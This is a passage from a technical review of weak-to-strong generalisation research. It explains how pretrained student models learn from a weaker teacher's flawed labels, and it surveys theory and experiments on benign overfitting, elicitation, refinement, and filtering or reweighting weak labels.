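With plentiful data, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. Oh, Song and Yun prove that, if training stops at a suitable early point, the student gives the true answer for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. Its accuracy on the weak labels is therefore no higher than the teacher's accuracy on the true ones. In the run with 20,000 labels, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% early on, then fell as the student fitted the wrong labels. In such runs, final test accuracy was often near or below the teacher's.

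They observed this decline but did not prove that it must occur. They attribute it to correct labels losing their influence once the student has learned the task. If the student gives the true answer a probability of 99%, a correct label pulls on its output with a strength of 0.01 and a wrong label with a strength of 0.99. One wrong label then pulls as hard as 99 correct ones and can make the student unlearn the hard signal. When data is scarce, the student fits wrong labels early by memorising noise, so the imbalance is smaller.

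More weak labels can therefore first help and then hurt a student that trains to the end. Oh, Song and Yun looked for this pattern in images of handwritten digits. They put two digits side by side, both odd or both even, and asked which. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, and replaced the borders with noise. The table gives average accuracies over five runs:

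| Weak labels | Teacher | Student | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, which is consistent with the theory. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of one to four points across runs, so five runs are weak evidence for the exact shape.

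### How far this applies to language models

Large language models have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, so they could in principle memorise their weak labels. The linear results would apply most directly to these models if fine-tuning barely changed their features. But the theories also assume that the student starts from zero or from small random weights, and that its features have a simple structure that makes the proofs possible. Nobody has measured survival and contamination for a language model and its teacher.

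Small transformers can overfit harmlessly when the errors are random. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. It memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly. It first learned to add, giving the right answers even to the mislabelled problems, and only later fitted the wrong labels. Even then, its middle layers still computed the correct sums. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at higher error rates.

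However, networks do not always fit correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic and found that they began to fit wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the networks still learned the rule internally, but memorised labels hid it in their answers. Keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. A student could therefore have learned more from its weak labels than its answers show. More generally, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes poor test accuracy as typical when deep networks memorise corrupted labels.

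A weak model's errors follow patterns, so they are harder for a student to memorise harmlessly than random errors. Still, in Goel and colleagues' experiments, student models copied their teachers' errors about a third less often on test questions than on training questions. Roughly a third of the copying therefore did not carry over to new questions, as in benign overfitting. The rest either carried over or reflected mistakes the students would have made anyway.

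Some of Burns and colleagues' students lost accuracy during a single pass through the data. This loss looks more like Oh, Song and Yun's case with plentiful data than like memorisation.

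## What pretraining contributes

Most of the students in the last two sections start from zero or from random weights and learn only from the teacher's labels. A language model has already been pretrained when it receives its first weak label. According to the elicitation account, it acquired the relevant concepts during pretraining, and the weak labels only need to indicate which one the task requires. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should also be able to tell whether code does what the user asked for, so its supervisor doesn't need to teach it the difference.

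A model can need far fewer labels to identify a concept it already represents than to learn a new one. Suppose a model's features contain 1,000 unrelated rules for answering two-choice questions, one of which is correct. A teacher labels 200 questions and gets 30% of them wrong at random. The correct rule matches about 140 of the labels, while the best of the other 999 usually matches fewer than 125. But if the teacher's errors follow a flawed rule that is also among the 1,000, that rule matches all 200 labels, and the student will pick it. Elicitation therefore explains a gain only if the truth is more prominent in the student's features than the teacher's mistakes.

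### Signs that the student already has the concept

Burns and colleagues tested models on seven language tasks by putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Small models did poorly, but the largest came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on many tasks, so much of their ability was there before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped when the five answers came from a weak teacher, but the largest students still did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better.

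The pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, which limits the analogy with future models. The experiment in which AlexNet labelled pictures for DINO models avoids this problem, because DINO's pretraining used no labels. The two students still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. They trained on 40,000 ImageNet pictures, about 40 for each of the 1,000 classes, with roughly 17 of those 40 labelled wrongly. AlexNet's labels supplied the classes, and DINO's features probably grouped the pictures well enough for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. This stretches the idea of elicitation a little, because DINO had learned features that made the classes easy to learn, but not the classes themselves.

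Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if it is prominent in the student's features. They tried to make human preferences more salient by first training the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations and candidate responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though it also raised the strong ceiling. Stopping training at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the candidate responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have contained hints about what makes a response good.

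Salience also rose during training on the weak labels. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read the true answer from the model's final features:

| Training of the model | Labels for the probe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Correct | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Correct | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | No probe | 82% |

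The two probes used the same kind of labels, so the six-point rise must come from the fine-tuning on weak labels, which closed 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe on the fine-tuned student's features was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the features contained more information about the truth than the answers did. Fine-tuning may also have made the teacher's mistakes more salient, and the student's final layer learned from weak labels alone, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore those mistakes.

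### A student that starts near the truth

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn the elicitation account into a theorem. They use a single-index model, in which the answer depends on the input through one direction only:

answer = f(v · x)

Here x is the input, v is a unit vector, and f is a fixed curve. The student starts with f and has to learn v. The teacher uses a somewhat different direction, so its errors are systematic, and the student could reproduce all of them by learning that direction.

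In this theory, pretraining uses unlabelled inputs, which vary more along one direction than along any other. The student finds this direction and starts from it, so it starts close to the truth if the direction is close to v. The inputs don't determine which end of the direction should count as positive, so the weak labels first settle that. This is a pure case of elicitation, because the labels have to supply only one bit of information.

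Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d with v, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues study curves such as z³ − 3z, which have no overall slope or curvature that a student could detect when its direction is far from v. For this curve, the signal that guides the student is proportional to the square of the correlation, so it is about 4,900 times weaker at a correlation of 0.01 than at 0.7. They adapt an earlier theorem to prove that a student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress if its number of examples grows only in proportion to d, even if all of its labels are correct.

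### When the pull towards the truth outweighs the teacher's bias

Near the truth, the situation is different. Let r be the distance between the student's direction and v. Yao and colleagues prove that, within some region around v:

progress towards v ≥ μr² − φr

The left-hand side measures how far a small training step on weak labels moves the student towards the truth. On the right, μ describes how steeply the loss on correct labels rises around v, and φ is the most that the teacher's errors can change the step. The first term is larger whenever r is above φ/μ. For example, if μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.05, training pulls the student towards the truth at any distance above 0.1. Further away, weak and correct labels lead to similar steps. Close to the truth, the teacher's bias makes up a large part of the step, and progress stalls.

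The theorem for the whole training run follows the same pattern. Its upper bound on the student's squared distance from the truth starts at the edge of the region and falls towards 2(φ/μ)² (0.02 in the example) plus a term that grows with the training step size.

However, this limit does not show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher. A student that adopts the teacher's direction matches every weak label, so training would not move it any further. If the teacher is inside the region, the inequality therefore implies that the teacher's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. The limit on the student's squared distance is never below 2(φ/μ)², so it is always higher than the teacher's squared distance. If the teacher is outside the region, the student is closer to the truth, but it already was before training on the weak labels. The theorem explains why a good start is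 useful and why progress stalls, but any gain over the teacher that it guarantees comes from pretraining.

The region that the theorem guarantees is also small, with a radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the curve. The largest radius is for a smoothed ReLU, which is not one of the hard curves on which a random start fails. In simulations, students about 50 degrees from the truth could still improve, and Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to their worst-case assumptions. At that distance the teacher's bias was slightly larger than the pull (0.288 against 0.245 in one setting), but the bias need not point directly away from the truth.

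### Combining two imperfect directions

The simulations come closer to showing how a student can overtake its teacher. They used 200 dimensions and a teacher whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. Students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more ended up better than the teacher, and one that started at 0.1 never did. We learn little about the weak labels from this comparison, because the successful students were closer to the truth than the teacher from the start. Another simulation is more informative because its student, with a starting correlation of about 0.4, was initially worse than its teacher but overtook it when the learning rate was suitable.

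A simple calculation suggests why. If the student starts with a correlation of 0.4, the teacher has a correlation of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated, then the direction halfway between them has a correlation of 0.58. Averaging raises the correlation because it keeps what the two directions share and weakens their separate errors. A student moving towards the teacher's direction passes close to this halfway point. If it continues, it loses the benefit of its start and takes on more of the teacher's error. In the simulations, long training eventually brought the student's error back towards the teacher's.

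On this view, pretraining gives the student a second estimate of the truth, with its own errors. This estimate helps most if its errors differ from the teacher's. That fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain less from teachers whose mistakes resemble their own.

The estimate can fail in two ways. If the favoured direction barely stands out in the unlabelled inputs, pretraining picks up only noise. If the direction stands out but is only weakly related to the task, the student still fails, and more pretraining of the same kind would not help. The student failed in this way in a simulation where the direction's correlation with the truth was 0.1.

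### Students from hundreds of stages of pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested how much pretraining a real student needs. As students, they used publicly released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with billion-parameter models from the same families as teachers. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses was preferred, in one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They trained each student for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled examples, tested it on 4,000 others, and averaged the results over five runs.

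Students from the earliest pretraining checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers. With more pretraining, the students overtook the teachers, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, students from about the first 15 checkpoints failed. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints more often early on, so these 15 reach only step 4,000 of 143,000, or about 3% of pretraining.

The early students had 6.9 billion parameters but almost no pretraining, so they would probably do badly on this task even with correct labels. The study compares students with their teachers, not with the strong ceiling at each checkpoint. It therefore shows that size alone does not make a strong student, but it does not show whether later students copy a smaller share of the teacher's errors or are simply better at the task.

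The researchers also trained linear probes on correct labels, to measure how clearly each checkpoint's features represented the preferred response. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they compared two predictors of the student's accuracy: the accuracy of the probe and the model's ordinary evaluation loss. The table gives the share of the variation in student accuracy that each one accounts for:

| Student and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
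|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases, which supports the idea that a gain depends on how salient the concept is. However, Yao and colleagues describe the student as a linear layer on a frozen model, so it is nearly the same kind of classifier as the probe, except that it is trained on weak labels. This similarity makes the link less surprising. Many other properties of a model also improve early in pretraining, so a correlation over this period can't show that salience causes the gain.

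### If pretraining narrows the search but does not give the answer

Pretraining may roughly identify what matters for a task without giving the model a good first guess. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses this case. The student is a two-layer network that predicts a reward, which is a sum of single-index parts, one for each of several tasks. For each task, pretraining gives the student a low-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself.

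In their simulation, the inputs have 1,024 dimensions and each subspace has 128. A random direction within the subspace has a correlation of only about 0.09 with the correct one, an angle of 85 degrees. This is much further off than the 50 degrees at which Yao and colleagues' students could still improve, so the teacher here has to contribute more than a choice between two opposite directions.

Two features of the training method make up for the poor start. The student generates its own inputs, which lie almost entirely in the subspace for the target task, and the method transforms the teacher's scores in a way that strengthens the signal when the correlation is low. If s is the dimension of the subspace, the student needs about s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Standard training from a random start needs about d^(p−1), where p describes how hard the curve is to detect from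 far away. In the simulation, p is 4, and the formulas give roughly 1,400 examples for the student and one billion for standard training. The neurons for the target task that started in a favourable position reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction within 10,000 steps.

Like the previous theorem, this one doesn't show that the student becomes better than its teacher at the target task, because the accuracy it guarantees is no higher than the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the teacher because it learns the target task and also keeps its features for other tasks, which the specialised teacher never had.

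They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, which can make a student lose its features for related tasks. In the simulation, neurons for a second task drifted until their correlation with the first task's direction was about 0.8. But ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and did not transform the labels. The result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, since a student with correct labels could also use inputs from the subspace.

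The theory may also explain why extra training on conversations helped Burns and colleagues' students, since that training could have concentrated the students' inputs on the target task. However, the proof covers only the first layer of the network and requires the target curve to be symmetrical around zero.

### Having the student rewrite the labels

A weak label is the teacher's flawed attempt at an answer, but it also indicates which kind of answer the teacher is attempting. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use that indication without using the flawed answer itself.

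One paper treats a pretrained language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, or latent concepts. In its main example, the aim is to make a model talk like a pirate while still answering correctly. The teacher is a small model, Falcon-7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The teacher had a distorted version of the right concept.

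Suppose a student trains directly on such labels, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the untuned model. Somerstep and colleagues prove that its error is at least:

(teacher error + η² × untuned model's error + η × overlap) / (1 + η)²

The overlap is the error that the teacher and the untuned model share. With a teacher error of 0.4, an untuned error of 0.5, an overlap of 0.1 and η = 1, the lower limit on the student's error is 1.0/4 = 0.25. The student cannot eliminate its error, however many weak labels it gets, because it can only combine two flawed models. But the limit is below the teacher's error, so the result does not rule out the student outperforming the teacher. As in the calculation with two directions, a mixture of two models with different errors can have a lower error than either.

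Their alternative, called refinement, has three steps:

1. Put some of the teacher's labelled examples in the student's prompt.
2. Have the untuned student write new answers to the remaining questions.
3. Fine-tune the student on those new answers.

The teacher's examples now only have to identify the concept. When asked about the film, GPT-3.5 used the pirate style from the examples and named Paul Newman.

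In the theory, the chance that the student picks the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The rate depends on the square of c, the alignment between the teacher's version of the concept and the correct one. If c halves, the student needs about four times as many examples. The teacher's distortion therefore increases the number of examples the student needs, but the student doesn't reproduce the distortion in its answers.

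This requires the student to already have the correct concept. The proof also assumes that the teacher's distortion doesn't resemble any of the student's other concepts. That assumption could fail for human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing may have a concept of what people would say, including their errors. The examples would then fit that concept at least as well as they fit the truth.

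In the experiments, four small models taught GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate, and GPT-4o graded the results for content and style. Direct training on the weak labels taught the style but substantially lowered the content scores, while refinement kept them close to the untuned model's. Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo and that model then trains GPT-4o-mini. On questions that test truthfulness, content scores out of 10 were 7.1 to 7.6 with refinement and 2.9 to 5.3 with bootstrapping, but bootstrapping produced a stronger pirate style with three of the four teachers.

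On mathematics problems, direct training often made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate than it was without fine-tuning, while refinement improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either method.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that a student should count as showing weak-to-strong generalisation only if it beats its own untuned version as well as its teacher. This is a fair test of whether weak labels add anything to pretraining. Some of Burns and colleagues' chess students failed it, but in Goel and colleagues' experiments, students on average finished above both their own starting accuracy and their teachers' accuracy.

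Refinement can't supply a concept the student didn't learn in pretraining. According to Yao and colleagues, *Limitations of Refinement Methods for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep et al., 2025) proves that a student without the right latent concept cannot reliably identify the intended behaviour from biased weak labels.

### Gains without pretraining

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalisation. Yet several theories in earlier sections prove gains for students without pretraining, such as random feature networks. Yao and colleagues respond that those theories show what is possible in principle, while their own claim is about language models.

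The proofs are compatible because they assume different tasks and different amounts of data. In the random feature networks, the target is simple and the number of weak labels can be unlimited. In Yao and colleagues' model, the target has no simple part, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, d. The student without pretraining fails there partly because it has too few examples. For a curve like z³ − 3z, p is 3, so by the formula that Awano and Suzuki cite, standard training could succeed from a random start with about d² examples. With 10,000 dimensions, that would be 100 million examples instead of some multiple of 10,000.

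Both sides' explanations also depend on something other than the labels favouring the truth over the teacher's errors. Pretraining can do this in a language model, while a random feature network does it through its design, which makes simple patterns quick to learn. The two sides disagree about whether the tasks that matter in practice are simple enough for an untrained network to learn before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

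The checkpoint study provides a little evidence that a network's design alone is not enough for it to outperform its teacher at judging chatbot responses. The first Pythia checkpoint, an untrained network, did not outperform its teacher after training on 4,000 weak labels. But 4,000 labels are very few for a network without pretraining, and if its features stayed frozen, it could not learn better ones.

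## Filtering, reweighting and overruling weak labels

Students already drop many of their teachers' errors without help, so removing or correcting wrong labels helps only when the student would otherwise copy the errors. Those errors are mostly systematic, and systematic errors are also the hardest to recognise without correct labels.

### Asking the teacher the same question several times

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trust a label more if the teacher repeats it when the question changes form. They give the teacher several versions of each question, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions and using GPT-4o to rewrite mathematics problems. They then calculate p_k, the share of versions for which the teacher answers k.

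Their first method is filtering. It uses the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread:

entropy = −(sum over answers of p_k × log p_k)

The entropy is zero if the teacher always gives the same answer and highest if every answer is different. Guo and Yang train the student on the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

The second method, reweighting, keeps all the questions but multiplies the training loss on each answer by a reliability score:

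reliability of answer k = exp(p_k / T) / (sum over answers j of exp(p_j / T))

The temperature T controls how strongly the score favours frequent answers. Guo and Yang set it to 0.2.

In their example, the teacher answers five versions of a question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for 2% and 0.4 for each of the other two answers, so the entropy is 1.05 (using natural logarithms). Five different answers would give 1.61. The reliability scores are about 0.16 for 2% and 0.42 for each of the others. Since 5% and 10% also each occur twice, 2% carries about 8% of the question's total weight instead of 20%. The question as a whole also counts for less, because its answers have an average weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for a question that the teacher always answers the same way.

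Suppose the right answer is 5%, but the teacher answers 10% every time. The entropy is 0 and the reliability is 1, so filtering keeps the wrong label and reweighting gives it full weight. Reordering the options catches one kind of systematic error, because a teacher that always picks the first option will give different answers as the order changes. But neither method catches an error that the teacher repeats however the question is presented.

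Consistency still says something about accuracy. On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose.

### Cleaner labels or more data

Guo and Yang tested both methods on four pairs of models. The table shows the accuracy of three students, all taught by Llama2-7B, on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and ETHICS (a set of moral judgements). The teacher scored 40.4% on MMLU and 79.0% on ETHICS.

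| Dataset and student | Plain training | Filtered, same amount of data | Filtered, all versions | Reweighted, all versions | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama2-13B | 44.4% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 50.9% |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 50.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 50.7% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, Llama3-8B | 44.8% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| ETHICS, Llama2-13B | 67.2% | 81.3% | 76.5% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
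| ETHICS, Mistral-7B | 73.4% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS, Llama3-8B | 60.5% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 86.5% |

Filtering with all versions of the questions beat plain training in 14 of the 16 combinations of models and datasets, tied in one and did worse in one. On MMLU, it raised the PGR of Llama2-13B from 0.39 to 0.91 but lowered that of Mistral-7B from 0.55 to 0.28. Reweighting also beat plain training in 14 combinations. Filtering did better than reweighting in ten of the 16 and worse in five.

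These comparisons favour the new methods, because the extra versions of each question give the student more training data. When Guo and Yang cut the filtered data to the size of the original dataset, the PGR of Llama2-13B on MMLU was 0.40. Nearly all of its rise to 0.91 therefore depended on the additional data, not on removing unreliable labels.

On ETHICS, filtering helped even with the same amount of data. Plain training had left all three students less accurate than their teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 79.0%, so the students must have got many questions wrong that the teacher got right. Training on more consistent labels prevented much of this loss in accuracy.

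Some published PGRs look dramatic only because the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. On GSM8K, a Mistral-7B teacher scored 11.6%, and the ceiling for its Llama3-8B student was 12.6%. The student scored 9.2% after plain training, 10.5% after filtering and 12.4% after reweighting, which gives PGRs of −2.43, −1.07 and 0.85. PGR divides by the one-point gap between teacher and ceiling, which is about as large as the standard error of a single score on the 1,319 test questions. On ETHICS, the same teacher was more accurate than the ceiling, so PGR has no useful meaning there.

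### What filtering throws away

Burns and colleagues tried a simpler filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. The teachers' confidence correlated well with their accuracy, so the remaining labels were cleaner. But the filter helped only when the original labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

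One reason is that training on hard examples usually helps. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct labels and varied the difficulty of the examples, which they measured by the smallest model that could reliably get each one right. With the number of examples held fixed, accuracy generally rose as they included harder ones, although large models often did well after training on easy examples.

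In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles became better on average, but on the hardest puzzles, those rated above 2,000, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. A filter that keeps only the labels a weak teacher is sure of will tend to keep easy examples, so it can have the same effect.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues measured this loss in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*. Their teacher wrote ten step-by-step solutions to each mathematics problem, and they kept a problem only if enough of the ten reached the same answer. As they raised this threshold, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy first rose with the threshold and then declined.

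Their solution has two stages. In the first, the student trains on the problems that pass the filter. In the second, this improved student solves the discarded problems several times, and the researchers keep the answers on which it is consistent. A fresh copy of the student's pretrained model then trains on both sets. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets:

| Models and dataset | Plain training | After filtering | After adding relabelled problems |
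|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (0.07) | 80.3% (0.99) | 81.5% (1.21) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% (0.36) | 34.4% (1.13) | 35.2% (1.21) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% (0.51) | 71.1% (0.83) | 72.9% (0.90) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% (0.66) | 21.2% (1.20) | 21.8% (1.27) |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, so moderate filtering helped a great deal even though it removed hard problems. The second stage added 0.6 to 1.8 points. On the 500-problem MATH test, its gains amount to only three or four problems. The researchers also tested the DeepSeek models on a larger set of about 5,000 problems, where the best two-stage student scored 21.3% and the best first-stage student scored 20.0%.

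The relabelled problems needed a filter as well. When Shi and colleagues added all of the improved student's answers, including the inconsistent ones, accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or fell. The best thresholds also differed considerably between tasks, and finding them requires correct answers to test against.

How much filtering helps can depend on how many expert labels the student also has. Xu, James and Ryu dropped about half of their tissue images, keeping those on which BiomedCLIP was most confident, which raised the accuracy of its labels from 72.8% to 83.6%. The filter lowered the student's AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 when the training set included 20 or fewer expert labels, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were 50 or more. When expert labels are scarce, losing examples harms the student more than keeping extra wrong labels does, but once it has more expert labels, the systematic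 errors in the weak ones do more harm than the smaller dataset.

### Using the student's features to find errors

A researcher could also look for labels that don't fit the student's representation of the examples. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the features of Llama 3 8B to predict the weak labels, then dropped the 10% of examples on which a classifier disagreed most strongly with the teacher. One classifier predicted the majority label among an example's 50 nearest neighbours, and another was a linear probe with a penalty on large weights.

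The filtered data usually produced worse students than plain training. Students trained on the classifiers' predictions instead of the weak labels also did poorly. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of the model, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

These failures make sense if the classifiers mainly find errors that the student would not have learned anyway, namely wrong labels surrounded by correct ones. A wrong label passes the filter if the labels around it are wrong in the same way. The filter may also remove correct labels on unusual examples.

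Burns and colleagues were similarly disappointed by a method that follows naturally from the theory of neighbours. They had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, but this brought no improvement on the tasks they selected.

EleutherAI instead concludes from its results that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Later experiments with better filters suggest this isn't true in general.

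### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses correct labels from one dataset to find a teacher's errors on another. The trust function is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal features at the end of its answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers train it on questions with known answers, use it to score the teacher's answers to new questions, and keep the highest-scoring answers.

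For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples:

| Training data | Knowledge, OLMo2-13B student | Knowledge, Qwen3-14B student | Chess, Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% | 38.1% |
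| Weak labels the teacher is most confident in | 75.1% | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Weak labels the trust function selects | 80.9% | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% | 39.9% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | *43.1%* | *52.6%* | *6.9%* |

Selecting labels by the teacher's confidence was hardly better than selecting at random, and slightly worse for the Qwen students. The trust function did much better for the OLMo student because it had learned from correct labels how the teacher's internal states look when its answers are wrong, so it can reject an answer even when the teacher is confident.

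Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's. By their measure, the OLMo student achieved 12% of the possible improvement with random weak labels and 96% with trusted ones. The corresponding PGRs would be 0.83 and 0.99, because the untrained student was already far more accurate than its teacher and would have a PGR of 0.81. PGR can therefore be high even when training on the weak labels has barely improved the student.

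The advantage was smaller in mathematics. A Qwen3-8B student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 26.0% on competition problems after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones. These students learned by reinforcement learning rather than by copying answers.

### Why trusted labels can beat correct ones

In chess, a Qwen3-14B student trained on the trusted labels did better than one trained on correct labels, even though about 5% of the trusted labels were wrong by the dataset's standard. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two checks to find out why.

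The trust function favoured easy puzzles, so they first chose weak labels at random but with the same mix of difficulty:

| Training data | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Weak labels with matched difficulty | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trusted weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
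| Trusted puzzles with correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles with correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the smallest student's gain. They slightly hurt the two largest students, as Shi and colleagues' results would suggest, but something else about the trusted examples more than offset this.

In the second check, the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with those the dataset lists as best. This should have raised accuracy if the remaining errors were harmful, but accuracy fell slightly. Many of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves were good, and a chess engine often rated them above the dataset's moves.

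The 14-billion-parameter student also did better with correct labels on the trusted puzzles (43.6%) than on random ones (39.9%), so the choice of puzzles helped even when all the labels were correct by the dataset's standard. The researchers found that the trusted examples pushed the student's features in more similar directions during training, which may be part of the reason. The student can therefore do better than a strong ceiling trained on randomly chosen examples, and a PGR above 1 need not mean that weak labels are better than correct ones.

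A better student can then become a better teacher for a larger model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with a 0.6-billion-parameter chess model and trained a series of larger models, each on trusted labels from the one before. The last model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. Without the trust function, the chain reached 39.1%.

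The method depends on having correct labels for a similar task. The chess trust function learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection as the unlabelled ones. Trust functions became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a task with a different format, such as chess after multiple-choice questions. Deciding how many labels to keep can also require correct labels. In one test, the researchers used a small labelled sample to find a threshold that would keep the error rate below 10%, and only 16.1% of the examples passed.

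*Accuracy Is Not Value* reaches a related conclusion about choosing among several teachers. Correct labels are needed only for what the unlabelled data cannot determine, and the number needed to choose a teacher does not grow with the size of the student's representation.

### Letting the student back its own answer

Instead of discarding a doubtful label, training can give the student's own answer a vote. Burns and colleagues do this with the confidence loss. The student trains towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer:

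target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer

The student's answer here is 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as 1. This stops the student from becoming confident in the same answer to every question, but it requires knowing roughly how common each answer is. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

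Suppose the teacher assigns "correct" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. If α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves slightly further from the teacher. Even if the teacher assigned "correct" a probability of 0, the target would be 0.75. A question's own label therefore cannot push the student across the threshold, although training on other questions still can.

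The confidence loss tends to preserve the predictions that the student makes early in training. This helps if the student has by then learned the task but not the teacher's errors. When the gap between student and teacher was large, stopping training at the best point, rather than the point chosen using weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with the standard loss. With the confidence loss it raised PGR by only about 5 points, so that loss already provided most of the benefit of stopping at the best point.

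The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. For smaller students it performed slightly worse than the standard loss, and on some datasets it made little difference or reduced performance.

In EleutherAI's experiments, the confidence loss did better than the standard loss on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no difference, a result at least this good would occur only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which also account for the size of the differences, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The loss's failures were probably larger than its typical successes. EleutherAI adds that Burns and colleagues' results would predict only a small effect for models this small. The experiment therefore neither contradicts nor reproduces the large gain in the widest gap.

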